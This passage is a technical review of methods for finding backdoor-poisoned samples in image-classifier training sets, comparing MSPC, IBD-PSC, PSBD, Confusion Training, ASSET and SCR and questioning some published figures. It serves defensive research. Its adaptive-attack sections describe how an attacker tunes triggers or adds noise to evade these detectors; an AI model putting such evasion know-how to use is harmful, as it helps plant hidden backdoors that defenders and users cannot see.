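With the mask fixed, the upper level is easy to solve. An image's score counts towards the sum only when *w<sub>i</sub>* = 0, so the sum is smallest when images with positive scores are marked as suspects and those with negative scores are left among the clean images. The threshold is therefore zero, and no score can equal it when the number of multipliers is odd.

Pal and colleagues present this as a way to avoid setting a threshold by hand. But if *s* is the share of masked copies that keep the label, then

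MSPC = *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1,

which is positive when *s* exceeds one half. The built-in threshold is a majority vote, with six of the eleven copies enough to flag an image. Had the score counted a changed label as −10 instead of −1, zero would have required more than ten elevenths, which means all eleven copies. The defender no longer has to pick a number for each dataset, but the scoring rule contains one, and nothing in it sets a limit on how many clean images go over the line.

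### How well the repair detects poison

Pal and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models without data augmentation and averaged three trials. They mostly poisoned 10% of the training set, with some further runs at 5%. These are the CIFAR-10 results at the zero threshold:

| Attack | TPR, 10% poisoned | FPR, 10% poisoned | TPR, 5% poisoned | FPR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.156 | 1.000 | 0.166 |
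| Blended | 0.999 | 0.104 | 0.831 | 0.132 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.996 | 0.143 | 0.984 | 0.137 |
| TUAP | 0.990 | 0.151 | 0.859 | 0.163 |
| Trojan | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| WaNet | 0.879 | 0.113 | 0.999 | 0.101 |

(Trojan uses a patch that the attacker computes by working backwards from a network's last layer.)

The mask finds the Blended trigger that plain brightening destroys. It also works against Adaptive-Blend at a 0.3% poisoning rate, with a TPR of 0.904 and an AUROC of 0.905. None of the four other detectors compared exceeded 0.46. But the FPR was 0.12. If the 0.3% means 150 relabelled images, MSPC caught about 136 of them and flagged nearly 6,000 clean ones, a precision of about 2%.

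False positives almost disappear on datasets with more classes. The FPR was 0.005 or 0.006 on Tiny ImageNet and between 0.003 and 0.006 on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The TPR was at least 0.935 on both.

STRIP had a higher AUROC than MSPC on most of the CIFAR-10 attacks, for example 0.9996 against 0.951 on BadNets. Unlike MSPC, though, it needs trusted clean images.

MSPC fails most clearly on DFST, an attack that repaints the whole image in the colours of a sunrise. Its AUROC was 0.575, little better than guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.175 over the three trials. SD-FCT, which compares an image's internal representation before and after transformations such as rotation, reached 0.886. A likely reason is that DFST's trigger consists of colour and tone spread over the whole picture, so a mask cannot isolate it and brightening distorts it. Pal and colleagues acknowledge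 the weakness but give no TPR or FPR for this attack.

Two other groups have since run MSPC on CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues used the published code with its default settings and largely reproduced the BadNets result, with a TPR of 1.000 and an FPR of 0.144. On WaNet the TPR was only 0.551, with an FPR of 0.186. They suspect the difference arises because Pal and colleagues left out WaNet's "noise mode", which adds the randomly warped cover samples. That is plausible because cover samples train the model to respond only to one exact warp, and masking and clipping leave little of that warp intact.

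In Lin and colleagues' tests of ten attacks on balanced data, MSPC flagged an average of 86% of poisoned images and 19% of clean ones, compared with 79% and 21% for SCALE-UP. In that comparison, the mask mainly helped to find more poisoned images and spared few clean ones. When the largest class was a hundred times the size of the others, the share of BadNets images that MSPC flagged fell from 92% to 23%.

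### Why a tenth of the clean images remain

In Pal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the false positive rate never fell below 0.10, and on the two datasets with 200 classes it never rose above 0.006. These bounds roughly match a single class's share of each dataset, 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for the other two. The match may arise because the mask creates a new default label, an explanation Pal and colleagues do not discuss.

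Once the mask has hidden everything except the trigger's position, clean images are almost black, with a few faint pixels where the trigger would be. The model is therefore likely to give most of them the same label, and clean images that had this label from the start keep it at every multiplier. The same thing happens in the white airplane example, except that the image there is white instead of nearly black.

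The published examples fit this explanation. A masked CIFAR-10 image of class 3 is classified as class 1, the target class, at all four multipliers shown. The label of a masked ImageNet photograph changes from class 1 to class 4, also at all four. Accidental matches could not produce a false positive rate of 10%, because if each masked copy independently received one of ten labels at random, six or more of the eleven copies would match the original's label for only about 0.03% of images.

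The AUROC figures point the same way. Under the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, MSPC had an AUROC of 0.9526 and flagged 10.4% of clean images and practically all the poisoned ones. Nearly all of the missing 0.0474 must therefore come from the flagged clean images. Dividing one by the other,

0.0474 / 0.104 ≈ 0.46.

A flagged clean image outscores a randomly chosen poisoned one 46% of the time, counting ties as half. At 50%, the two would be impossible to tell apart by score. A slightly higher threshold would therefore not release these clean images. For BadNets the figure is 31%, so some of the false positives are closer to the threshold.

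If this explanation is right, the wrongly flagged clean images are concentrated in one class. On Tiny ImageNet, an FPR of 0.006 amounts to about 540 clean images, more than the 500 in a whole class. CIFAR-10 accuracy also falls by six to nine percentage points after retraining, about what losing most of one of its ten classes would cause.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Lin and colleagues' false positive rates for MSPC on balanced data range from 8.4% to 29.6% depending on the attack, so one class cannot account for all the false positives. In Hou and colleagues' BadNets run, the AUROC was 0.980, so at most 4% of clean images can have had the top score, although MSPC flagged 14.4%. Pal and colleagues got the same AUROC when they replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer.

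The default label also isn't always the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the whole training set poisons every image of the target class. If Pal and colleagues applied that rate to Label-Consistent and TUAP, as they state, the false positives in those runs must all have come from other classes. A count of false positives by class would settle most of this, but they report only totals.

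They also don't report a run on unpoisoned data. In such a run, all the suspected samples would be clean, and the mask would fit whatever those images had in common.

### The adaptive test

Pal and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and has the fitted mask. In a BadNets-like setting, the poisoned images initially averaged an MSPC of 0.991 and the clean images −0.684. The attacker then changed the trigger to make the model's output on the masked and brightened image differ as much as possible from its output on the original image. With that model and mask, the poisoned average fell to −0.725, below the clean average, and the attack still succeeded every time.

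The researchers next poisoned 10% of a training set with the new trigger, trained a new model and ran MSPC from the beginning. They report a mean AUROC of 0.9546 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3333, and conclude that the attack failed.

The printed deviation is impossible. Three scores with a mean of 0.9546 add up to 2.8638. No AUROC can exceed 1, so the lowest of the three is at least 0.8638, and the widest possible spread is 1, 1 and 0.8638. The standard deviation is then

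√[ (0.0454² + 0.0454² + 0.0908²) / 2 ] ≈ 0.079,

or 0.064 if one divides by three instead of two. The printed figure is more than four times the maximum. Reading it as a variance makes matters worse, since the largest possible variance is about 0.006. A missing zero would explain it, because 0.0333 is possible, but that is a guess. The mean may be correct, and it is close to the 0.951 for ordinary BadNets, but the paper gives no usable measure of how much the three runs differed.

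Even if the mean is right, it covers only one fairly weak form of the attack. Pal and colleagues suggest the trigger may have failed because the mask is not unique or because the trigger's effect does not carry over to a newly trained model. An attacker could respond by training several models, fitting a mask to each and designing one trigger against all of them. This needs only computing time and no control over the victim's training, but Pal and colleagues did not try it.

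## Changing the model instead of the image: scaled weights and dropout

Brightening an image goes wrong when pixel values reach their maximum. The numbers inside a network have no such limit, so a defender can change the network instead of the image. The IBD-PSC method multiplies some of the network's learned parameters, while PSBD switches off random parts of the network. Both need access to the model's internals, which a defender who trained the model to inspect a dataset already has.

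### Scaling the features

*IBD-PSC* works on batch-normalisation layers, which are common in image networks. The network turns a picture into features, numbers that register things such as edges and textures. A batch-normalisation layer standardises each feature and then rescales it:

*b* = γ · (*a* − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here *a* is the incoming value, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training. In a finished model, all of these except *a* are fixed.

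Hou and colleagues multiply both γ and β by 1.5, so the output becomes exactly 1.5*b*. The effect resembles brightening the image, but without clipping any values.

Growth alone would change few labels, because it would raise the evidence for every class by about the same factor. But later layers still subtract their old means. If every value entering a batch-normalisation layer has grown by a factor *c*, then (leaving out ε) the layer's output is

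*c*·*b* + (*c* − 1)(γμ/σ − β).

The first term is the ordinary output scaled up, and the second is the same for every image. The second term may be what moves unrelated clean images towards the same label. A poisoned image can keep its predicted label if the trigger's features are strong enough to outweigh this term, or if the term happens to favour the target class.

The full procedure is as follows:

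1. Scale the last batch-normalisation layer, then the last two, and so on, checking the error on 100 trusted, labelled clean images each time.
2. Stop at the first number of layers, *k*, for which the error exceeds 60%.
3. Make five models, with the last *k*, *k* + 1, …, *k* + 4 layers scaled.
4. Take the label *y*′ that the unscaled model gives the suspect image, and average the five scaled models' confidence in it.
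5. Flag the image if this average exceeds 0.9.

The average is the parameter-oriented scaling consistency, or PSC:

PSC(*x*) = (1/5) Σ<sub>*i*=*k*</sub><sup>*k*+4</sup> *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)<sub>*y*′</sub>,

where *F<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)<sub>*y*′</sub> is the probability that the model with *i* scaled layers gives to *y*′. To exceed 0.9, the five confidences must add up to more than 4.5, so a single one below 0.5 clears the image. This is much stricter than the majority vote in MSPC. Using confidence instead of labels also helps. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, a version that only checked whether the label held flagged 9.8% of clean test images outside the target class, compared with 1.9% for the standard version.

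Scaling too many layers destroys the trigger's effect as well. A ResNet-18 has twenty batch-normalisation layers, and the procedure typically started from about the last ten. When Hou and colleagues scaled all twenty, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.664 on the Blended attack and from 0.980 to 0.224 on Label-Consistent.

### The theorem and the results that do not fit it

Hou and colleagues also offer a proof that scaling exposes a backdoor. They assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. A backdoored network must assign triggered pictures of trucks, cats and everything else to the target class, and from this they derive that the target class has the widest cloud. Far from the centre, the widest cloud is always the densest. If two clouds share a centre, then at distance *r* from it

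log *p<sub>t</sub>* − log *p<sub>c</sub>* = constant + (*r*²/2)(1/σ<sub>*c*</sub>² − 1/σ<sub>*t*</sub>²),

where *p<sub>t</sub>* and *p<sub>c</sub>* are the densities of the target class and another class, and σ<sub>*t*</sub> and σ<sub>*c*</sub> are their widths. If σ<sub>*t*</sub> is larger, the last bracket is positive and the target class wins once *r* is large enough. Scaling increases *r*, so clean images should end up in the target class. Poisoned images are there already and keep their label.

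The theorem applies to any single layer, given enough scaling, but the experiments do not consistently support this. When only the first batch-normalisation layer was scaled by 100,000, models attacked with BadNets and WaNet classified every clean image as the target class. Under Adaptive-Patch, a patch-based relative of Adaptive-Blend, only 0.4% of clean images were classified that way. Because of this instability, the method scales several layers by a small factor instead.

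The theorem also implies that if scaling sends all clean images to the target class, clean images that belong to that class keep their label, and the detector should flag them. In practice most of them lose it. Under several attacks, the scaled models shifted their predictions for these images towards a class that is hard for the network to classify, such as cat, which Hou and colleagues call unexpected. This reduces false positives, but it means that the theorem does not explain why the method works with a factor of 1.5.

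### IBD-PSC on a training set

Like SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC is mainly meant to filter inputs to a deployed model. Hou and colleagues also ran one test on training sets, using CIFAR-10 and three attacks: BadNets, WaNet with its cover samples, and BATT, whose trigger is a 16-degree rotation of the whole image.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | AUROC | Samples removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.066 | 1.000 | 7,985 |
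| WaNet | 1.000 | 0.081 | 0.998 | 9,119 |
| BATT | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.994 | 8,536 |

These false positive rates are well above 0%, although the paper's text describes them as close to it. At the paper's usual poisoning rate of 10%, the BadNets run removes all 5,000 poisoned images and nearly 3,000 clean ones. The count for WaNet is about 470 higher than its false positive rate implies, perhaps because it includes cover samples.

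Still, the errors are less stubborn than those of MSPC. For BATT, dividing the shortfall in AUROC by the FPR, as for MSPC, gives

0.006 / 0.079 ≈ 0.08,

so a flagged clean image outscores a random poisoned one only about 8% of the time, compared with 46% for MSPC under the Blended attack. A higher threshold would therefore release most of the clean images that IBD-PSC flags, if the defender knew where to put it.

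The paper tests its cleaning method on only three attacks and one dataset, which is narrow evidence. None of the three is a clean-label attack, and the paper gives no training-set results for lower poisoning rates. It does give results for test images at lower rates. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the AUROC for BadNets was still 0.955. For WaNet at the same rate, the paper reports a TPR of 0.791, an FPR of 0.864 and an AUROC of 0.936. These cannot all be right, because that TPR and FPR allow an AUROC of at most 0.82.

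Hou and colleagues also ran the detector on models trained without poison. Across five models per dataset, it flagged 2.1–3.0% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, 6.1–7.0% of German traffic signs, and less than 0.4% of images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Like Guo and colleagues, they suspect overfitting on the traffic signs. If the CIFAR-10 rate held for training images, cleaning an unpoisoned set of 50,000 would remove between 1,000 and 1,500 of them.

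### Dropout as a disturbance

Dropout normally keeps a network from depending too heavily on any one unit during training. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) use it to find poisoned samples in a training set. They train the model without dropout, then apply dropout inside each residual block when scoring samples.

They first measured how much a prediction's confidence varied from one random pass to the next. Confidence varied less for poisoned BadNets images than for clean ones, as expected. But it sometimes varied as much for poisoned WaNet images as for clean ones, and it varied slightly more for poisoned Adaptive-Blend images. Brightening the images threefold before applying dropout didn't solve the problem, and for WaNet it further narrowed the gap between poisoned and clean images.

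The label itself was more informative. At a suitable dropout rate, clean images changed label in about 80% of passes and poisoned ones almost never. Li and colleagues call such a change a prediction shift. Some clean images keep their label but lose much of their confidence, so the final score, prediction shift uncertainty (PSU), measures the loss of confidence:

PSU(*x*) = *P<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) − (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*k*</sup> *P<sub>c</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>(*x*).

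Here *c* is the label that the model gives the image without dropout, *P<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is its confidence in that label, and *P<sub>c</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>(*x*) is its confidence in that label on the *i*th pass with dropout. This *k* counts passes, not layers, and was 3 in the experiments that established the effect. A low PSU is suspicious, whereas a high score is suspicious in SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC.

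Here are four invented images, again with "bird" as the target class:

| Image | Label without dropout | Confidence without dropout | Three passes with dropout | Average | PSU |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Clean truck | truck | 0.98 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Poisoned truck | bird | 0.99 | 0.97, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Clean bird | bird | 0.97 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Clean, blurred cat | cat | 0.42 | 0.15, 0.09, 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

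With a threshold of 0.35, the defender keeps the clean truck and removes the other three. The clean bird is wrongly removed because dropout barely changes its confidence. The blurred cat is also wrongly removed. It loses more than two thirds of its confidence, but that confidence started so low that its PSU could not have exceeded 0.42. IBD-PSC would not flag the cat, since it flags only images whose confidence stays high.

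### Choosing the dropout rate

The dropout rate must be high enough to change the predicted labels of clean images without also changing those of poisoned ones. The defender can't measure the poisoned images separately, so Li and colleagues use trusted clean images, equal in number to 5% of the training set. They look for a rate that shifts about 80% of predictions on the trusted images and gives the largest difference in the share of shifted predictions between those images and the whole training set.

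The second condition works because poisoned images lower the training set's average. If a share π of the set is poisoned and never shifts, while clean images shift at rate *s*, the training set as a whole shifts at (1 − π)*s*. The gap is then

*s* − (1 − π)*s* = π*s*.

With *s* = 0.8, the gap is 0.08 when 10% of the data is poisoned but only 0.008 when 1% is. A gap that small could easily arise because the model has trained on one set of images and not the other. PSBD nevertheless found 98.2% of the poisoned samples in an Adaptive-Blend attack with 1% of the data poisoned, so the 80% rule may be enough to find a workable dropout rate.

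### The "neuron bias" explanation

In the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model, about 60% of the clean training images whose predicted labels shifted under dropout moved to class 3, cat. In the BadNets and WaNet models, nearly all moved to the target class. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "neuron bias", in which training leaves some paths through the network predisposed to a particular class. When dropout removes much of the evidence for the pictured object, the network predicts the favoured class instead. A backdoor strengthens the bias towards the target class, so poisoned images keep their label.

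As evidence, they compare the network's final features for a clean picture and for the same picture with a trigger. The features have little in common without dropout but become almost identical with it. This supports the idea of a fallback class but is a problem for the detector. If the features no longer distinguish the two pictures, the fallback class rather than the trigger is keeping the poisoned image's prediction at "bird", and the prediction for a clean image of a bird should stay the same too.

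On Tiny ImageNet, most clean images whose predictions shifted went to a class other than the target, yet poisoned images still kept their label. The trigger must still influence the network there, so a shared fallback class cannot fully explain why poisoned images keep their label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little theory behind it.

### How many clean images PSBD loses

Li and colleagues tested seven attacks, mostly at a 10% poisoning rate, and averaged ten trials of each. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the trusted images' scores.

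| Dataset | Average TPR | Average FPR | Range of FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.136 | 0.104–0.184 |
| GTSRB | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.115–0.212 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.121 | 0.039–0.222 |

PSBD reliably finds poisoned samples in these tests, including those from WaNet and Adaptive-Blend, but it also flags many clean images. Its average FPR on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 6,100 of 45,000 clean images. In the Adaptive-Blend run, it caught about 491 of 500 poisoned samples and flagged about 9,100 clean ones, a precision of 5%. Halving the poisoning rate for the other six attacks lowered the average TPR on CIFAR-10 to 0.973 and raised the FPR to 0.152. The TPR fell most for the Blended attack, to 0.899.

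The results on Tiny ImageNet suggest that images like the blurred cat contribute to the losses. The models attacked with Trojan and ISSBA had accuracies of 47% and 46%, compared with about 60% for the other five. They also had the highest false positive rates, at 22.2% and 20.9%, while no other model exceeded 11%. A model that has not learned its task well predicts more images with low confidence, and low confidence cannot fall much further. In a real dataset, such images may be rare or unusual ones that are particularly important for training the final model.

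### Clean images in the target class

Li and colleagues do not break down PSBD's false positives by class, so they leave open how many clean birds it flags. For IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP, Hou and colleagues give such figures for clean CIFAR-10 test images:

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
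| Blended | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 57.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |

Under every attack, brightening has its highest false positive rate on the target class. Scaling the parameters mostly avoids this, but under WaNet it still flags more than two thirds of the clean images in that class. An overall false positive rate hides this loss. If a tenth of the clean images belong to the target class, the overall rate for parameter scaling under WaNet is about 14%, but removing the flagged images would leave few genuine examples of the class for training.

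### What each method needs

| | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | PSBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | labels only | parameters and confidences | ability to insert dropout, and confidences |
| Predictions per image | 6 | 6 | 4 with three passes, plus the search for a dropout rate |
| Trusted clean images | none, or 100 per class for the normalised variant | 100, with labels | 5% of the size of the training set, without labels |

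Searching for a dropout rate adds the most computation. Trying nine rates with three passes each takes 27 extra predictions per image. The trusted images may be harder to get. For CIFAR-10, PSBD needs 2,500 of them, while IBD-PSC worked with as few as 25 in some tests. Dropout also makes the PSU score random, whereas SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC always give an image the same score if the model is unchanged.

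IBD-PSC depends on batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers do not use. PSBD has no such requirement, but Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) extends the idea of scaling a model's internals to text-to-image generators. It scales cross-attention, the mechanism through which the prompt guides the image, and it screens inputs to a trained model, not training samples.

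### Tests by other groups

*TED++* (2025), by another group, counts IBD-PSC among the most effective filters for deployed models. Lin and colleagues tested ten attacks on balanced CIFAR-10 data, and IBD-PSC flagged an average of 91% of poisoned images and 10% of clean ones. It flagged more poisoned images than SCALE-UP or MSPC did, and about half as many clean ones.

IBD-PSC did worse than its averages on two clean-label attacks. It found only 69% of the poisoned images from Sleeper Agent, and under Narcissus it flagged 25% of the clean images. Uneven class sizes reduced its accuracy more. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, the average TPR fell to 43% and the FPR rose to 24%, so a poisoned image was less than twice as likely to be flagged as a clean one.

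PSBD also did worse when other researchers tested it. When Yang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, its average TPR was 74%, largely because it found almost none of the poisoned samples from two clean-label attacks.

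## Comparing each sample with trusted clean data

SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and PSBD use trusted clean images, if at all, only to choose settings or to work out which scores are normal. A defender can also use these images to judge each sample directly, either by training a model to behave differently on samples unlike the trusted ones or by comparing a sample's features with those of trusted images from the same class.

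### Confusion Training

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced Confusion Training, which uses mislabelled trusted images to produce a model that fits little besides the poison. If a truck is labelled "frog" in one training step and "ship" in the next, the model can't learn anything useful from a truck's features. None of the trusted images carries the trigger, so their labels don't contradict the rule that the trigger means "bird".

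The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Take a batch of suspect samples with their given labels, and a batch of trusted images with random wrong labels.
3. Adjust the model to fit both batches, with much more weight on the mislabelled one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, choosing new wrong labels each time.
5. Flag every sample whose given label the model still predicts.

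The loss in step 3 is

*L* = (1/λ) · *L*<sub>suspect</sub> + ((λ − 1)/λ) · *L*<sub>mislabelled</sub>.

With λ = 20, for example, the mislabelled batch would have 95% of the weight. The wrong labels have to keep changing, because a large network could memorise fixed ones while also fitting the suspect data. They also have to be wrong rather than random, because a model that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 matches a tenth of the labels and so would flag a tenth of the clean images. Training the model away from the true labels lowers that rate.

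Qi and colleagues run several rounds, and after each one they set aside the highest-loss samples, which are mostly clean, so that poisoned samples make up a growing share of the training data. They also test which classes seem to contain two distinct groups of samples, and flag samples only in those classes. The trusted images don't need human labels, because the model from step 1 is accurate enough to show which label to avoid.

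With 2,000 trusted images, Confusion Training found at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with an FPR between 0.3% and 3.5%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 2.2% of the images, or about 1,100. With only 250 trusted images, it flagged 12.5% of the unpoisoned dataset, and its FPR under Adaptive-Blend reached 21.4%. A small trusted set represents the clean data less well, so the model can still fit many clean images that differ from the trusted ones. Confusion Training gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121.

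### ASSET

Wrong labels can also weaken the trigger if it resembles the target class. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, creates such a trigger by optimising a faint pattern to indicate the target class as strongly as the class's own features do. It needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.05% of the training set. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that Confusion Training missed all 25.

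Contrastive scoring trains a model by lowering a loss on trusted images in one step and raising a loss on suspect images in the next. Clean images in the suspect set resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only the second step affects poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

The loss on trusted images is the variance of the model's raw class scores:

*L*<sub>var</sub>(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*=1</sub><sup>*k*</sup> ( *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*) )²,

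where *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the score for class *i*, *k* is the number of classes and *f̄*(*x*) is the average score. When this loss is low, the model has no preference for any class. The formula doesn't use labels. For labelled suspect data, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary classification loss instead, because it separates the two groups sooner.

This simple version fails when poison is rare. At a rate of 0.05%, only about one batch of 128 images in sixteen contains a poisoned sample, so the second step acts almost entirely on clean ones. It also fails when the backdoor takes many passes to learn, because by then the model has memorised which images are trusted, and clean suspects get a high loss too. Pan and colleagues therefore add a smaller comparison inside the main one:

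1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect data and keep it for its outputs.
2. Draw a trusted batch and a suspect batch. Lower the variance loss of a second model, the detector, on the trusted batch.
3. Train a small two-layer network on the ordinary model's outputs to answer 0 for the trusted batch and 1 for the suspect batch. Clean images occur in both batches, so the network can't be confident about them. Poisoned images occur only in the suspect batch.
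4. Select the suspects with the most confident answers of 1, and raise the detector's loss on those alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then flag the samples with an unusually high loss.

Pan and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled images from the CIFAR-10 test set as references. Over seven attacks, ASSET averaged a TPR of 95.8% and an FPR of 1.5%, compared with 83.5% and 5.0% for Confusion Training. It found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images. ASSET was also less sensitive to the poisoning rate. When BadNets poisoned half of the dataset, ASSET missed four of the 25,000 poisoned images, while Confusion Training missed them all. ASSET also works on unlabelled images collected for contrastive learning, where Confusion Training has no labels to falsify, and its average TPR there was 95.0%.

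Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist, because clean data never contain poisoned images by chance. If two distributions don't overlap, some rule can always separate them. This is true, but it doesn't show that 1,000 trusted images are enough to find the rule.

ASSET flags many samples even when none are poisoned. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, reports that on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ASSET flagged 37.0% of the images, about 18,500, and Confusion Training flagged 6.6%. The likely cause is step 4, which selects the most suspicious samples even when the whole batch is clean. Further training then exaggerates whatever made those samples stand out. At that rate, a company that removed every sample ASSET flagged would lose over a third of each clean dataset.

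An attacker who knows the defender's networks and trusted images can also add noise to each poisoned image to lower its loss. This cut the TPR to 60.6% for BadNets and 36.0% for Narcissus. When the defender used a different network than the attacker had prepared for, the TPR was at least 83% for every attack. But the FPR for the Sleeper Agent attack in the same test was 47.1%, and Pan and colleagues do not explain why.

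### SCR: rebuilding a sample from trusted ones

Confusion Training and ASSET both depend on an unusual training procedure. SCR instead trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and uses the trusted images afterwards. Yang and colleagues assume that trusted images of birds should account for most of the features the classifier detects in a clean bird image, but not for the trigger in an image of a truck labelled "bird".

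For each suspect sample, SCR takes the features *h<sub>i</sub>* from a late layer of the classifier. It then finds the mixture of trusted images with the same label whose features come closest:

minimise over α<sub>*i*</sub>: ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> α<sub>*ij*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup>*‖² + λ‖α<sub>*i*</sub>‖², with α<sub>*ij*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*j*</sub> α<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1.

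Here *h<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup>* are the features of trusted image *j*, and α<sub>*ij*</sub> is its share in the mixture. The term with λ discourages mixtures that rely on a single image. The part that the best mixture can't reproduce is the residual:

*r<sub>i</sub>* = *h<sub>i</sub>* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> α<sub>*ij*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup>*.

A large residual is not enough to convict a sample, since a clean bird in an odd pose may differ from all the trusted birds. Poisoned samples should differ from them in the same direction, because they share a trigger. SCR therefore models the residuals of each class *c* as two clouds, one centred on zero and the other displaced by a shift *u<sub>c</sub>*:

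*p*(*r* | *c*) = (1 − π<sub>*c*</sub>) · N(*r*; 0, *I*) + π<sub>*c*</sub> · N(*r*; *u<sub>c</sub>*, *I*).

N is a normal distribution with the same width in every direction, and π<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of samples in the displaced cloud. A standard fitting algorithm estimates π<sub>*c*</sub> and *u<sub>c</sub>* together.

The next step screens the classes. SCR computes the strength of each shift, *U<sub>c</sub>* = ‖*u<sub>c</sub>*‖/√*d*, where *d* is the number of features, and compares it with the other classes:

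*Z<sub>c</sub>* = (*U<sub>c</sub>* − median of all *U*) / MAD.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a class from the median. SCR examines a class further only if *Z<sub>c</sub>* exceeds 10, and keeps every sample in the other classes.

In a suspicious class, each sample's score is the length of its residual along the shared shift:

*s<sub>i</sub>* = *u<sub>c</sub>* · *r<sub>i</sub>* / ‖*u<sub>c</sub>*‖.

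This follows from the two-cloud model. The log ratio of the displaced cloud's density to the other cloud's density at *r<sub>i</sub>* is ‖*u<sub>c</sub>*‖*s<sub>i</sub>* − ‖*u<sub>c</sub>*‖²/2, so a higher score always makes the sample more likely to have come from the displaced cloud.

Here is an invented example with two features, one for wings and one that responds to the trigger patch. The trusted birds are at (2, 0) and (6, 0), the shared shift is along the second feature, and λ is zero.

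| Sample labelled "bird" | Features | Closest mixture | Residual | Size of residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clean bird | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean bird in an odd pose | (9, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Poisoned truck | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The odd bird has a larger residual than the poisoned truck, so ranking by residual size would make the bird look more suspicious. The score uses the residual's direction and correctly ranks the truck as more suspicious. When Yang and colleagues used size instead of direction, the average TPR fell from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

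The mixture also matters. When samples were compared only with the nearest trusted image, the TPR was 18.1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on the other two datasets. When they were compared only with the average of all trusted images in the class, it was 90.5% on CIFAR-10 but 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

Finally, SCR needs a threshold. It rebuilds each trusted image from the others in its class, scores it in the same way, and sets

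τ<sub>*c*</sub> = *s̄* + *t* · σ̂ · √(1 + 1/*m*),

where *s̄* and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the *m* trusted scores, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. With 30 trusted images and a nominal error of 1%, the threshold lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the trusted mean.

### What class screening does and where it fails

Without the screening step, the average FPR rises from 2.0% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10, from 0.4% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 0.2% to 63.0% on Tiny ImageNet, while the TPR barely changes. The fitting algorithm always returns some shift, even for a class with no poison, and the shift follows a direction in which the suspect images happen to stand out. The trusted images had no influence on that direction, so they stand out less and score lower than equally clean suspects, which makes the threshold too low.

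Screening protects most classes from this error, but not the target class. On CIFAR-10, an FPR of 1.96% is about 970 clean images. If they all come from the target class, SCR discards about a fifth of that class's clean images, although its threshold nominally allows 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, an FPR of 0.23% is about 230 clean images, nearly half of a class of 500. Under the TaCT attack on the same dataset, SCR discarded about 560, more than a whole class, so at least one other class must sometimes have passed the screening.

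On all three datasets without poison, SCR found no suspicious class and removed nothing. For routine cleaning, this is the most encouraging result of any detector in this section.

The screening assumes the attacker has a single target class. Suppose the attacker poisons six of ten classes, and these have shifts of about 2 while the four clean classes have shifts of about 1. The median is then about 2, so the poisoned classes look normal and SCR may remove nothing. Yang and colleagues restrict their claims to single-target attacks and leave multiple targets to future work.

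### SCR against eight rivals

Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks, with 30 trusted images per class. On two of the datasets, they dropped three clean-label attacks that did not reach an 80% attack success rate.

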